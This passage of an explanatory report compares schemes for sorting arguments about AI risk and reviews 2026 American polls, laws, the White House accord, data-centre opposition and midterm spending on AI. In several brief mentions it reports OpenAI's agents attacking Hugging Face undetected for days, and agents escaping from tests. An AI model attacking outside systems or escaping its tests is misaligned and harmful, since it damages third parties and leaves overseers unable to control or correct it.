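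People's actions are better evidence than their answers to pollsters, but they are hard to compare fairly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts about 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest in London, and the townspeople were opposing a nearby project that they could realistically stop and did stop.

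Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction does not seem to be enough to make people act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) draws on a poll in which most voters who held this belief did not rank AI among their top two issues.

#### Would action on present harms reduce the larger danger?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy eventually came together.

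Participants in Engagious's focus groups backed all six policies it tested, including government safety tests and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince everyone that AI could cause extinction, although it is easy to agree with a policy in a focus group.

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that politicians might instead adopt only a narrower measure, such as age limits for chatbots. Age limits might protect some children, but they would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

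## How do researchers and journalists sort the arguments, and do the categories fit?

Anyone who says that warnings of extinction distract from present harms has already sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Journalists often sort the debaters into two camps as well. Prospect magazine, for instance, described two warring visions of AI. Researchers have proposed finer schemes, and the four below differ mainly in what they sort: stories, groups of people, debates or harms. (Andreessen's list of five fears is a scheme too, but he drew it up in order to reject most of it.)

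### Four narratives

Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguish four stories that people tell:

- Existential risk: future systems may escape human control and could cause extinction.
- Effective accelerationism: AI will solve global problems, and its risks are minimal.
- Real, immediate societal risks: deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculation about the distant future.
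- Balanced risks: governments should deal with immediate and existential dangers together.

Gilardi and his co-authors published the scheme in an opinion article, as a proposal rather than a research result. They also counted news articles. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), which is about one of the co-authors, coverage of AI rose sharply in 2023 and 46 percent of articles on generative AI were negative. But a negative tone doesn't show which of the four stories an article told. Gilardi and his co-authors call for research into where the narratives come from and whose commercial or political interests they serve.

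Calling a view "balanced" praises it as well as describing it. The category also includes very different views, such as Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis that present harms could build up to a catastrophe, and the view that the two kinds of danger have nothing in common but both need attention.

### Three groups, one text each

Oldenburg and Papyshev sort people by how they judge the risks of AI. They compare three groups by examining a text from each on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents existential-risk campaigners, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, represents critical AI scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

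| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Catastrophe, unless safety comes first | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival, through global coordination | Ambition, through free markets | Justice, through community leadership |
| Science and technology | May slip out of human hands | Can solve any material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
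| Room for human choice | A brief chance to stop | Remove what holds markets back | Redistribute power, or inequality will grow |

Three texts allow a clear comparison but are a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. The texts also have different purposes. MIRI's describes a danger, Andreessen's is a rallying cry, and DAIR's explains how an institute intends to do research, for example by paying the community members who take part.

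Their main finding is that each group treats the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. They call this determinism, which seems too strong. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, and MIRI's warning has much the same form. Still, each text does offer only one remedy.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same habit in law. The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes in advance, although a use that looks harmless may cause harm in another setting. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used computing power (10²⁶ operations) as a threshold for regulation. It is unclear whether the narratives influenced these rules, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

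### Three debates

Anthis and colleagues looked for categories in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They used a program to find groups of words that occur in similar contexts, then gave each group a topic name. They also held 57 interviews in 2021 and 2023 to discuss earlier versions of these topics with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom took part in both years.

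Three debates emerged. The first, about method, is over whether developers should give AI rules written by experts or let it learn from enormous amounts of data. The second, about mind, is over whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, about morality, is mostly over whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

Each debate is a scale, and a person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the others. An investor and a safety campaigner might both expect AI to become a capable coworker but disagree completely about speed. The word groups also suggest that hope and fear are hard to separate. One group from Twitter, which the researchers labelled "existential risk", contains "take over" and "wipe out", but also "utopia".

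The interviews are less representative than the texts. Anthis found the participants through online events on LinkedIn, and half of them lived in the United States. People who build or sell AI for a living probably care more about the debate over method than most voters do.

### Seven areas of harm

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorts harms reported in the news into seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The researchers gathered 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 on news sites in six countries. The language model GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that reported a harm, summarised each harm and assigned it to a category. The researchers also categorised 300 harms by hand, and the model's answers closely matched theirs.

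The table shows the percentage of these articles that reported each kind of harm. The average article reported three harms, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
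| AI system safety and failures | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The differences between countries may partly reflect differences between newsrooms. The Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. The researchers also missed most articles behind paywalls.

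In the United States, they compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic or environmental harms appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.7 percent from left-leaning ones. The highest figure, 40.2 percent, came from the centre-right, which includes Forbes and Fortune. Right-leaning outlets more often reported malicious use (43.1 percent of articles, against 36.2 percent on the left) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent against 24.9 percent). The two sides hardly differed on misinformation. Right-leaning outlets supplied less than 6 percent of the American articles, so their figures are the least certain.

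The same category can contain opposite complaints. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour. Under system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. Similar percentages in this category would not mean that readers on both sides had heard the same warning.

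#### Is the coverage alarmist?

That depends on what researchers count. About 40 percent of the articles that Allaham and colleagues gathered reported a harm, but an article that mentions lost jobs may still be mostly enthusiastic about AI. A study by the European Commission's research centre, JRC (2025), found that mainstream media wrote about generative AI in a mostly positive tone and that unverified sources were more alarmist. But one of its examples of an alarmist theme is job displacement, which economists take seriously.

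*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) looks for the moral of each news story, meaning the reason somebody told it. North American stories were more cautionary than those from other regions. This difference was strongly associated with the general negativity of North American news, so it may reflect journalism there as much as AI itself.

### Six arguments in the four schemes

A good set of categories should have a place for each of the main arguments. The table tests the schemes on six of them.

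| Argument | Gilardi and colleagues | Oldenburg and Papyshev | Anthis and colleagues | Allaham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeats earlier automation | Missing | Missing | Missing | Half fits: lost jobs but not new ones |
| Loss of control | Fits: existential risk | Fits: MIRI | Split across all three debates | Fits: system safety |
| Cost of delay | Fits: accelerationism | Fits: Andreessen | Fits: morality ("speed up") | Missing |
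| Normal technology | Missing | Missing | Partly fits: mind ("tool") | Missing |
| Election misinformation | Fits: immediate risks | Partly fits: critical scholars | Partly fits: morality ("slow down") | Split: misinformation and malicious use |
| Institutional decay | Between immediate and existential risks | Partly fits: critical scholars | Missing | Split across several categories |

Anthis and colleagues wanted to understand how people make sense of AI, and Allaham and colleagues wanted to help risk assessors. Neither team set out to classify arguments, so this test of their categories is slightly unfair. The categories fit best for the arguments about loss of control and the harm from delay, where the predicted outcomes are most dramatic. They fit worst for the two arguments that AI will resemble earlier technologies.

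Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, are hard to categorise. They oppose hasty regulation, so Gilardi's scheme would probably put them with the accelerationists, though one can oppose a new law without wanting AI to develop as fast as possible. Gilardi and his co-authors could hardly have included Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on normal technology, which was published later, but the comparison with earlier automation was already decades old. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, study how elite American news media frame AI in terms of hype and disappointment, terms that could at least include a sceptic like Marcus.

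Allaham and colleagues kept only articles that reported a negative effect of an AI system, so they could not have found the harm caused by delay. For example, if a patient dies because a drug arrives too late, no AI system has harmed them.

Their categories divide election misinformation by intent. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake belongs under misinformation, while the fake reporters that Iranian operatives invented belong under malicious use. This distinction makes sense for drafting laws, since the two problems need different remedies. But the misinformation row alone doesn't show how much the press wrote about AI and elections, because it leaves out stories about deliberate deception.

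Institutional decay is scattered even more widely across the categories. A judge's reliance on a score she can't explain could come under system safety, which includes lack of transparency, or under human-computer interaction, which includes loss of human agency. A state no longer needing its taxpayers would count as a socioeconomic harm. The repository has a subcategory called "governance failure", but it covers regulators failing to keep up with AI, which is nearly the reverse of AI weakening a court.

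In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert described an AI "story crisis", in which big technology companies in particular tell stories to promote their own agendas. That might help to explain why institutional decay gets little attention, since no company profits from talking about it. It doesn't explain well why the comparison with earlier automation is absent, since that comparison suits AI companies.

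### What labels add and hide

In everyday argument, people label each other more often than they classify claims. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* describes effective accelerationists as direct opponents of "AI doomers" or "decelerationists". These labels are quick to use and sometimes useful. "Accelerationist" is the most informative because it names a policy and some people choose it for themselves.

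Andreessen does, according to Prospect, and he has also embraced "TESCREAList", from Gebru and Torres's acronym. The second label is less informative because it groups him with longtermists, many of whom want to slow down the technology he wants to speed up.

The label "doomer" conflates how likely a harm is with what should be done about it. Suppose two people both think that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and would otherwise greatly speed up growth. By Jones's reasoning, the one who gains more from extra wealth may accept the gamble while the other refuses it, so they could vote differently on a ban. Someone who puts the risk at only 1 percent might also support a short pause if they expected to lose little from it.

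People can also repeat a forecast about AI without the remedy proposed with it. Anthis and colleagues warn that investors may hear "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as "superintelligence is coming", and want to build it. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, had been critical in the decision to start the company.

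Labels also imply judgments. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament, and Grady and Castro's "hysteria" suggests that nobody needs to examine the evidence. "Luddite" compares critics to a historical movement in a way that suggests they are bound to be proved wrong. It also obscures what the Luddites complained about, which was often pay. An illustrator who uses AI but wants payment when companies train models on her drawings has more in common with the Luddite knitters of Nottingham than someone who refuses to own a smartphone does.

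These labels can mislead because some people's opinions fit more than one of them. The professionals whom Anthis interviewed tended to stress either the moral benefits of AI or its risks, which is some evidence that opinions do divide neatly. But one of them, Raymond, said in 2021 that somebody evil and creative could use such tools to leave a "swath of destruction", and in 2023 that AI might pull humanity out of its "downward spiral". Amodei is partly an accelerationist, given his hopes for medicine, and partly a doomer, given his calls to slow down. VentureBeat's *Apocalyptic panic and AI doomerism need to give way* is also hard to classify, since it compares fear of AI to fear of earlier technologies but calls for serious analysis of real risks.

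### Sorting by mechanism, time, evidence and remedy

An alternative is to ask four questions about each argument: how the harm or benefit would come about, when it would happen, what evidence there is, and what the argument's supporters want done. This is the author's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. Like Entman's functions of a frame, it covers cause and remedy, but it replaces moral judgement with timing and evidence.

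| Argument | Mechanism | Time | Evidence so far | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeats earlier automation | Machines take over tasks, and new tasks arise for people | Years to decades | Work recovered after earlier machines, but some trades did not | Retraining, income support |
| Loss of control | AI pursues goals that nobody intended, and people notice too late | Already in tests; disputed on a large scale | Agents attacked Hugging Face, but METR found no general attempt to gain lasting power | Pauses, outside evaluators, containment |
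| Cost of delay | Medical progress comes later, so more people die | Once AI is far more capable | Mostly forecasts | Faster development, fewer rules |
| Normal technology | Organisations adapt slowly to AI | Decades | Slow adoption by firms, but faster progress in persuasion than expected | Resilience |
| Election misinformation | Forgers and campaigns mislead voters cheaply | Now | Many AI adverts in 2026, but no measured effect on results | Disclaimers, records of origin |
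| Institutional decay | People hand over decisions and lose skills or influence | Gradual | A study of doctors' skills, and mostly imagined cases | Tools that leave decisions to people |

Sorted like this, many of the arguments are compatible. Somebody can expect new jobs to replace old ones over several decades, worry about agents that escape from tests this year, and want faster drug research. The real conflicts are narrower. People who fear a loss of control and people who see AI as normal technology disagree about whether ordinary engineering can contain it, and both sides have to explain the Hugging Face attack. Calls for a long pause on the most capable models also conflict with calls for faster medical research, because a pause would delay some of that research.

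Listing evidence and remedies in separate columns helps readers see when a simple precaution is worth taking despite thin evidence. Little research shows that AI weakens courts, but requiring judges to give their own reasons for a sentence takes very little effort. By contrast, there is good evidence that campaigns used AI adverts in 2026, but much less that disclaimers protect voters from false ones.

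The proposal also has weaknesses. An article that says AI is dangerous without explaining how would not fit anywhere in the table. The table also leaves out who should decide, which Oldenburg and Papyshev's dimensions capture better. Two people could agree on every entry in a row and both want outside audits, yet disagree about whether governments, companies or the affected communities should choose the auditors.

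## What do people fear, and which fears have politicians taken up?

Few poll respondents have read any of these schemes. They react to the dangers the pollster names, and in 2026 American pollsters named many. More people worry about hacking and job losses than about extinction, but the share who report each fear depends heavily on the question asked.

### Which fears are most common?

Fears are easiest to compare within a single poll, where people rate each one on the same scale. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October, putting some questions to only half of them. ABC's report, reprinted by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each outcome as AI grows.

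| Outcome | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

The third outcome is close to what Hartzog and Silbey fear for judges and teachers, and it worries almost as many people as lost jobs do.

In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters conducted between 28 February and 2 March, 80 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media (*Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). Fifty-two percent were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. Sixty percent felt confident that they could tell when something was AI-generated. At least 40 percent must therefore have been both concerned about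 trust and confident that they could spot AI content (80 + 60 − 100), so many voters probably worry more about other people's judgement than their own.

Answers about work show the same gap between oneself and others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Seventy percent thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. But only 30 percent of those with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. The unconcerned workers may be complacent, or they may expect the losses to fall on beginners, as the payroll data suggest.

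Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the wording of the question hardly changes this. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 71 percent expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years and 5 percent expected more. When Gallup and Bentley University asked about the next ten years, nearly eight in ten expected fewer, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

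Medical progress is the only one of the optimists' promises that has convinced most people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in just one of 13 areas, medical research. In the October ABC poll, 13 percent saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs, while 52 percent saw little or no chance.

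AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew put some of the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts and to the public. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent of the public, and 56 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The experts know the technology better, but many of them earn their living from it, and they are not necessarily experts on the labour market.

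### How the question shapes the answer

Within about a month, three polls asked Americans about the end of humanity, and the results look very different. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September under the same title as the March survey, reported that 73 percent were concerned. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), instead had respondents choose between degrees of risk, and the October ABC poll asked whether the risk was high.

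| Poll | What people judged | Strongest answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63%, adding "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73%, adding "somewhat" |
| ABC, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction as AI grows | 33% "high risk" | Not reported |

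Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could truthfully say that they are somewhat concerned and that the risk is moderate but not high. They would count towards Quinnipiac's 73 percent and Politico's 63 percent, but not ABC's 33 percent. The percentages giving the strongest answers are much closer together, at between 33 and 38 percent. "About a third of Americans think the danger is serious" is therefore a safer summary than Politico's, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, that 63 percent say AI could destroy humanity one day. Politico's summary is accurate, but readers can easily take "could" to mean "will".

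"Concerned" is a vague word. In March Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you about AI", and 38 percent were very concerned and 42 percent somewhat concerned. Six months later it asked about human survival, and the figures were 38 and 35 percent. People should find extinction either much less likely or much more alarming than AI in general, so the similar answers suggest that many were expressing general unease.

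Even specialists give inconsistent answers when asked for a probability. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable.

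#### Forced choices

Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose misuse and 33 percent chose agents. The question asked only which worry was greater, so the 33 percent leaves out people who worried about both but more about misuse. CBS News and YouGov asked about the two dangers separately in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using it to harm others.

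The same applies to competition with China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Yet most people in the CBS poll that week thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Campaigners for a slowdown could cite the first result alone, and their opponents could cite the second.

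Support for stopping AI depends on what "stop" means. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. When Politico asked about a pause, 48 percent were in favour and 31 percent wanted development to continue.

Polls record more opinions when they leave out a middle option. ABC's pollsters found that 57 percent of Americans consider AI bad for society and 42 percent consider it good. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent had a negative view and 11 percent a positive one, with the rest unsure or not answering. Similarly, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported in April that 51 percent of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 46 percent trusted Republicans more. In October, ABC's figures were 26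 and 19 percent, because 49 percent said they trusted neither.

#### Lists and people's own words

A pollster who reads out a list of reasons reminds people of some they might not have thought of. In March Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre (a building full of computers that train and run AI) three reasons, and 72 percent agreed that electricity costs were one of their reasons. In August survey researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and only 10 percent mentioned utility costs, according to the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). If that is 10 percent of all 1,000 people surveyed, rather than of the 65 percent who were opposed, it is still only about 15 percent of opponents.

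In 2021, Pew asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI why they felt that way. Job losses were among the most common answers, but only about a fifth of this group mentioned them.

### Has concern grown since 2021?

Public concern about AI has grown, though most of the increase came by 2023. Pew has repeatedly asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was 52 percent again in June 2026. Among young adults, however, that share kept rising and reached 55 percent this year, passing half for the first time. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

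Other survey questions show a second, more recent rise in concern. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. In the Bentley–Gallup surveys, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, after attitudes had improved for two years.

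Public concern did not clearly jump after the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from AI companies in September. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 53 percent that month, slightly lower than in March. Negative views in the Reuters/Ipsos poll rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which could be chance in a sample of that size. Apparently, most people either had made up their minds about AI before the summer or don't follow these events closely.

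Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI might end humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures in 2026 at 61 and 44 percent. As recently as March, Fox found Republicans more concerned than the average voter that AI would take control of humans. In October's ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats but only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

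The change may reflect loyalty to party leaders, since President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". But the questions also differed, and in Politico's September poll, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

#### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent in South Korea and a median of 34 percent across all 25 countries. South Koreans have the same chatbots as Americans, so exposure to the technology alone doesn't explain the worry. Britain seems to be moving closer to the American level of concern, judging by YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026.

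### Who do people trust with AI?

Few people trust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, 29 percent said "not so much" and 3 percent said they had a lot. In May CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities also thought they wanted medical progress.

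People have little more confidence in the government. Two-thirds of people in the May poll doubted that its policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In the January poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that has barely changed since 2023.

People want regulation anyway. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Someone can doubt that the government will regulate well and still prefer it to companies regulating themselves. But the question was easy to agree with, because Quinnipiac did not specify who would set the standards, and the only drawback it mentioned was slower development, which most people say they want.

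### From fears to laws

Politicians have acted most readily on deepfakes. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. More than half of states have rules on deepfakes in election campaigns. The public would go further. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38 percent wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political adverts, 45 percent wanted it to require disclosure, and only 11 percent wanted no regulation.

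Courts can overturn such laws even when they are popular. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the deepfake laws that California's governor had signed the year before, one of them on free-speech grounds.

Job loss is a more common fear but has led to far fewer laws. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on an October poll, says that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to protect the workforce. About as many say the same of keeping AI under human control. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covers AI in hiring, but it targets discriminatory software, not employers who stop hiring. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that large companies report how many workers they lay off because of AI. That would measure the problem without reducing it, but better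 measurement may be the sensible place to start because economists disagree so much about the employment data.

Fear of losing control has led to laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote a milder one that relied on companies publishing their safety plans, and Newsom signed it in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning about them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

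The weakness of a deadline like New York's is that a company has to notice the incident first, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than New York and proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to The Blaze.

#### Trump's "guardrail" and the White House accord

Trump instead presents losing to China as the main danger. In December 2025 he ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 91 percent of Americans considered guardrails important.

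On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes part of what Amodei had asked for, outside scrutiny, but gives the government no power to stop anything.

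The accord does not seem to have reassured many people. In the October ABC poll, about two weeks later, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 68 percent in Annenberg's August poll. Two-thirds also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Eighty percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved, but other Republicans were evenly split.

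### Data centres

Voters can object to a data centre in their own county, even if they can't do much about an AI model in California. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a swing in public opinion on data centres from cautiously optimistic to largely negative. In October, 72 percent opposed a new one in their community, including 58 percent of Republicans.

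Some campaigners say data centres stand for everything else people dislike about AI. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says they represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". Some evidence supports this. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose a local data centre.

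When people gave their own reasons for opposing data centres in the August survey, 28 percent mentioned the environment and only 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Annenberg also found that opposition to data centres rose sharply while views of AI as a whole stayed the same. If people opposed data centres mainly as a symbol of AI, their views of AI should have worsened too. Most of the opposition is probably about water, noise and electricity.

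A moratorium on data centres would please both people who fear extinction and people who worry about the local reservoir, and it might slow the training of new models if enough places adopted one. It would not make any existing model safer or save the job of anyone whose employer already uses AI. A company that paid for its own power and water could also win over many opponents of data centres without changing anything about its AI.

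### What did the midterms show?

On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to the survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. These votes are the firmest result of the midterms on AI, because people were voting on the question itself and not on a candidate with many other positions.

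The races for Congress are harder to interpret. Two networks of political groups, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, spent heavily on opposite sides. Public First wants stricter rules, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's campaign arm. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's funding lends some support to David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, but his side's money also comes from people who profit from AI.

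| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also spent mostly on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

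Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the most famous of those primaries, in Manhattan in June. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) say in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the technology industry's money "buried" him. But by Bloomberg's figures, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The industry's spending may have hurt him, but a lack of money on his side does not explain his loss.

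His defeat also hurt the winners. It mobilised people who wanted stricter rules, and after OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost, even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

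#### How much did AI matter to voters?

Miller and colleagues describe the Democratic victory as a warning shot to politicians who side with the AI industry. Exit polls offer some support for this view. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. Twenty-three percent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

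However, NBC's pollsters named data centres in the question, and a voter can call any number of things a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Similarly, in the earlier poll, most voters who thought AI could end humanity did not rank it among their top two issues.

The survey researchers have better evidence of a connection. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. They surveyed people only once, though, so some may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked had done so. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed his position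 in the months before the election, saying the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that he didn't mean it.

Democrats in Congress have taken up different fears. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate in Georgia, spoke on election night about tech magnates who build bunkers while warning of extinction. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised rules for chatbots.

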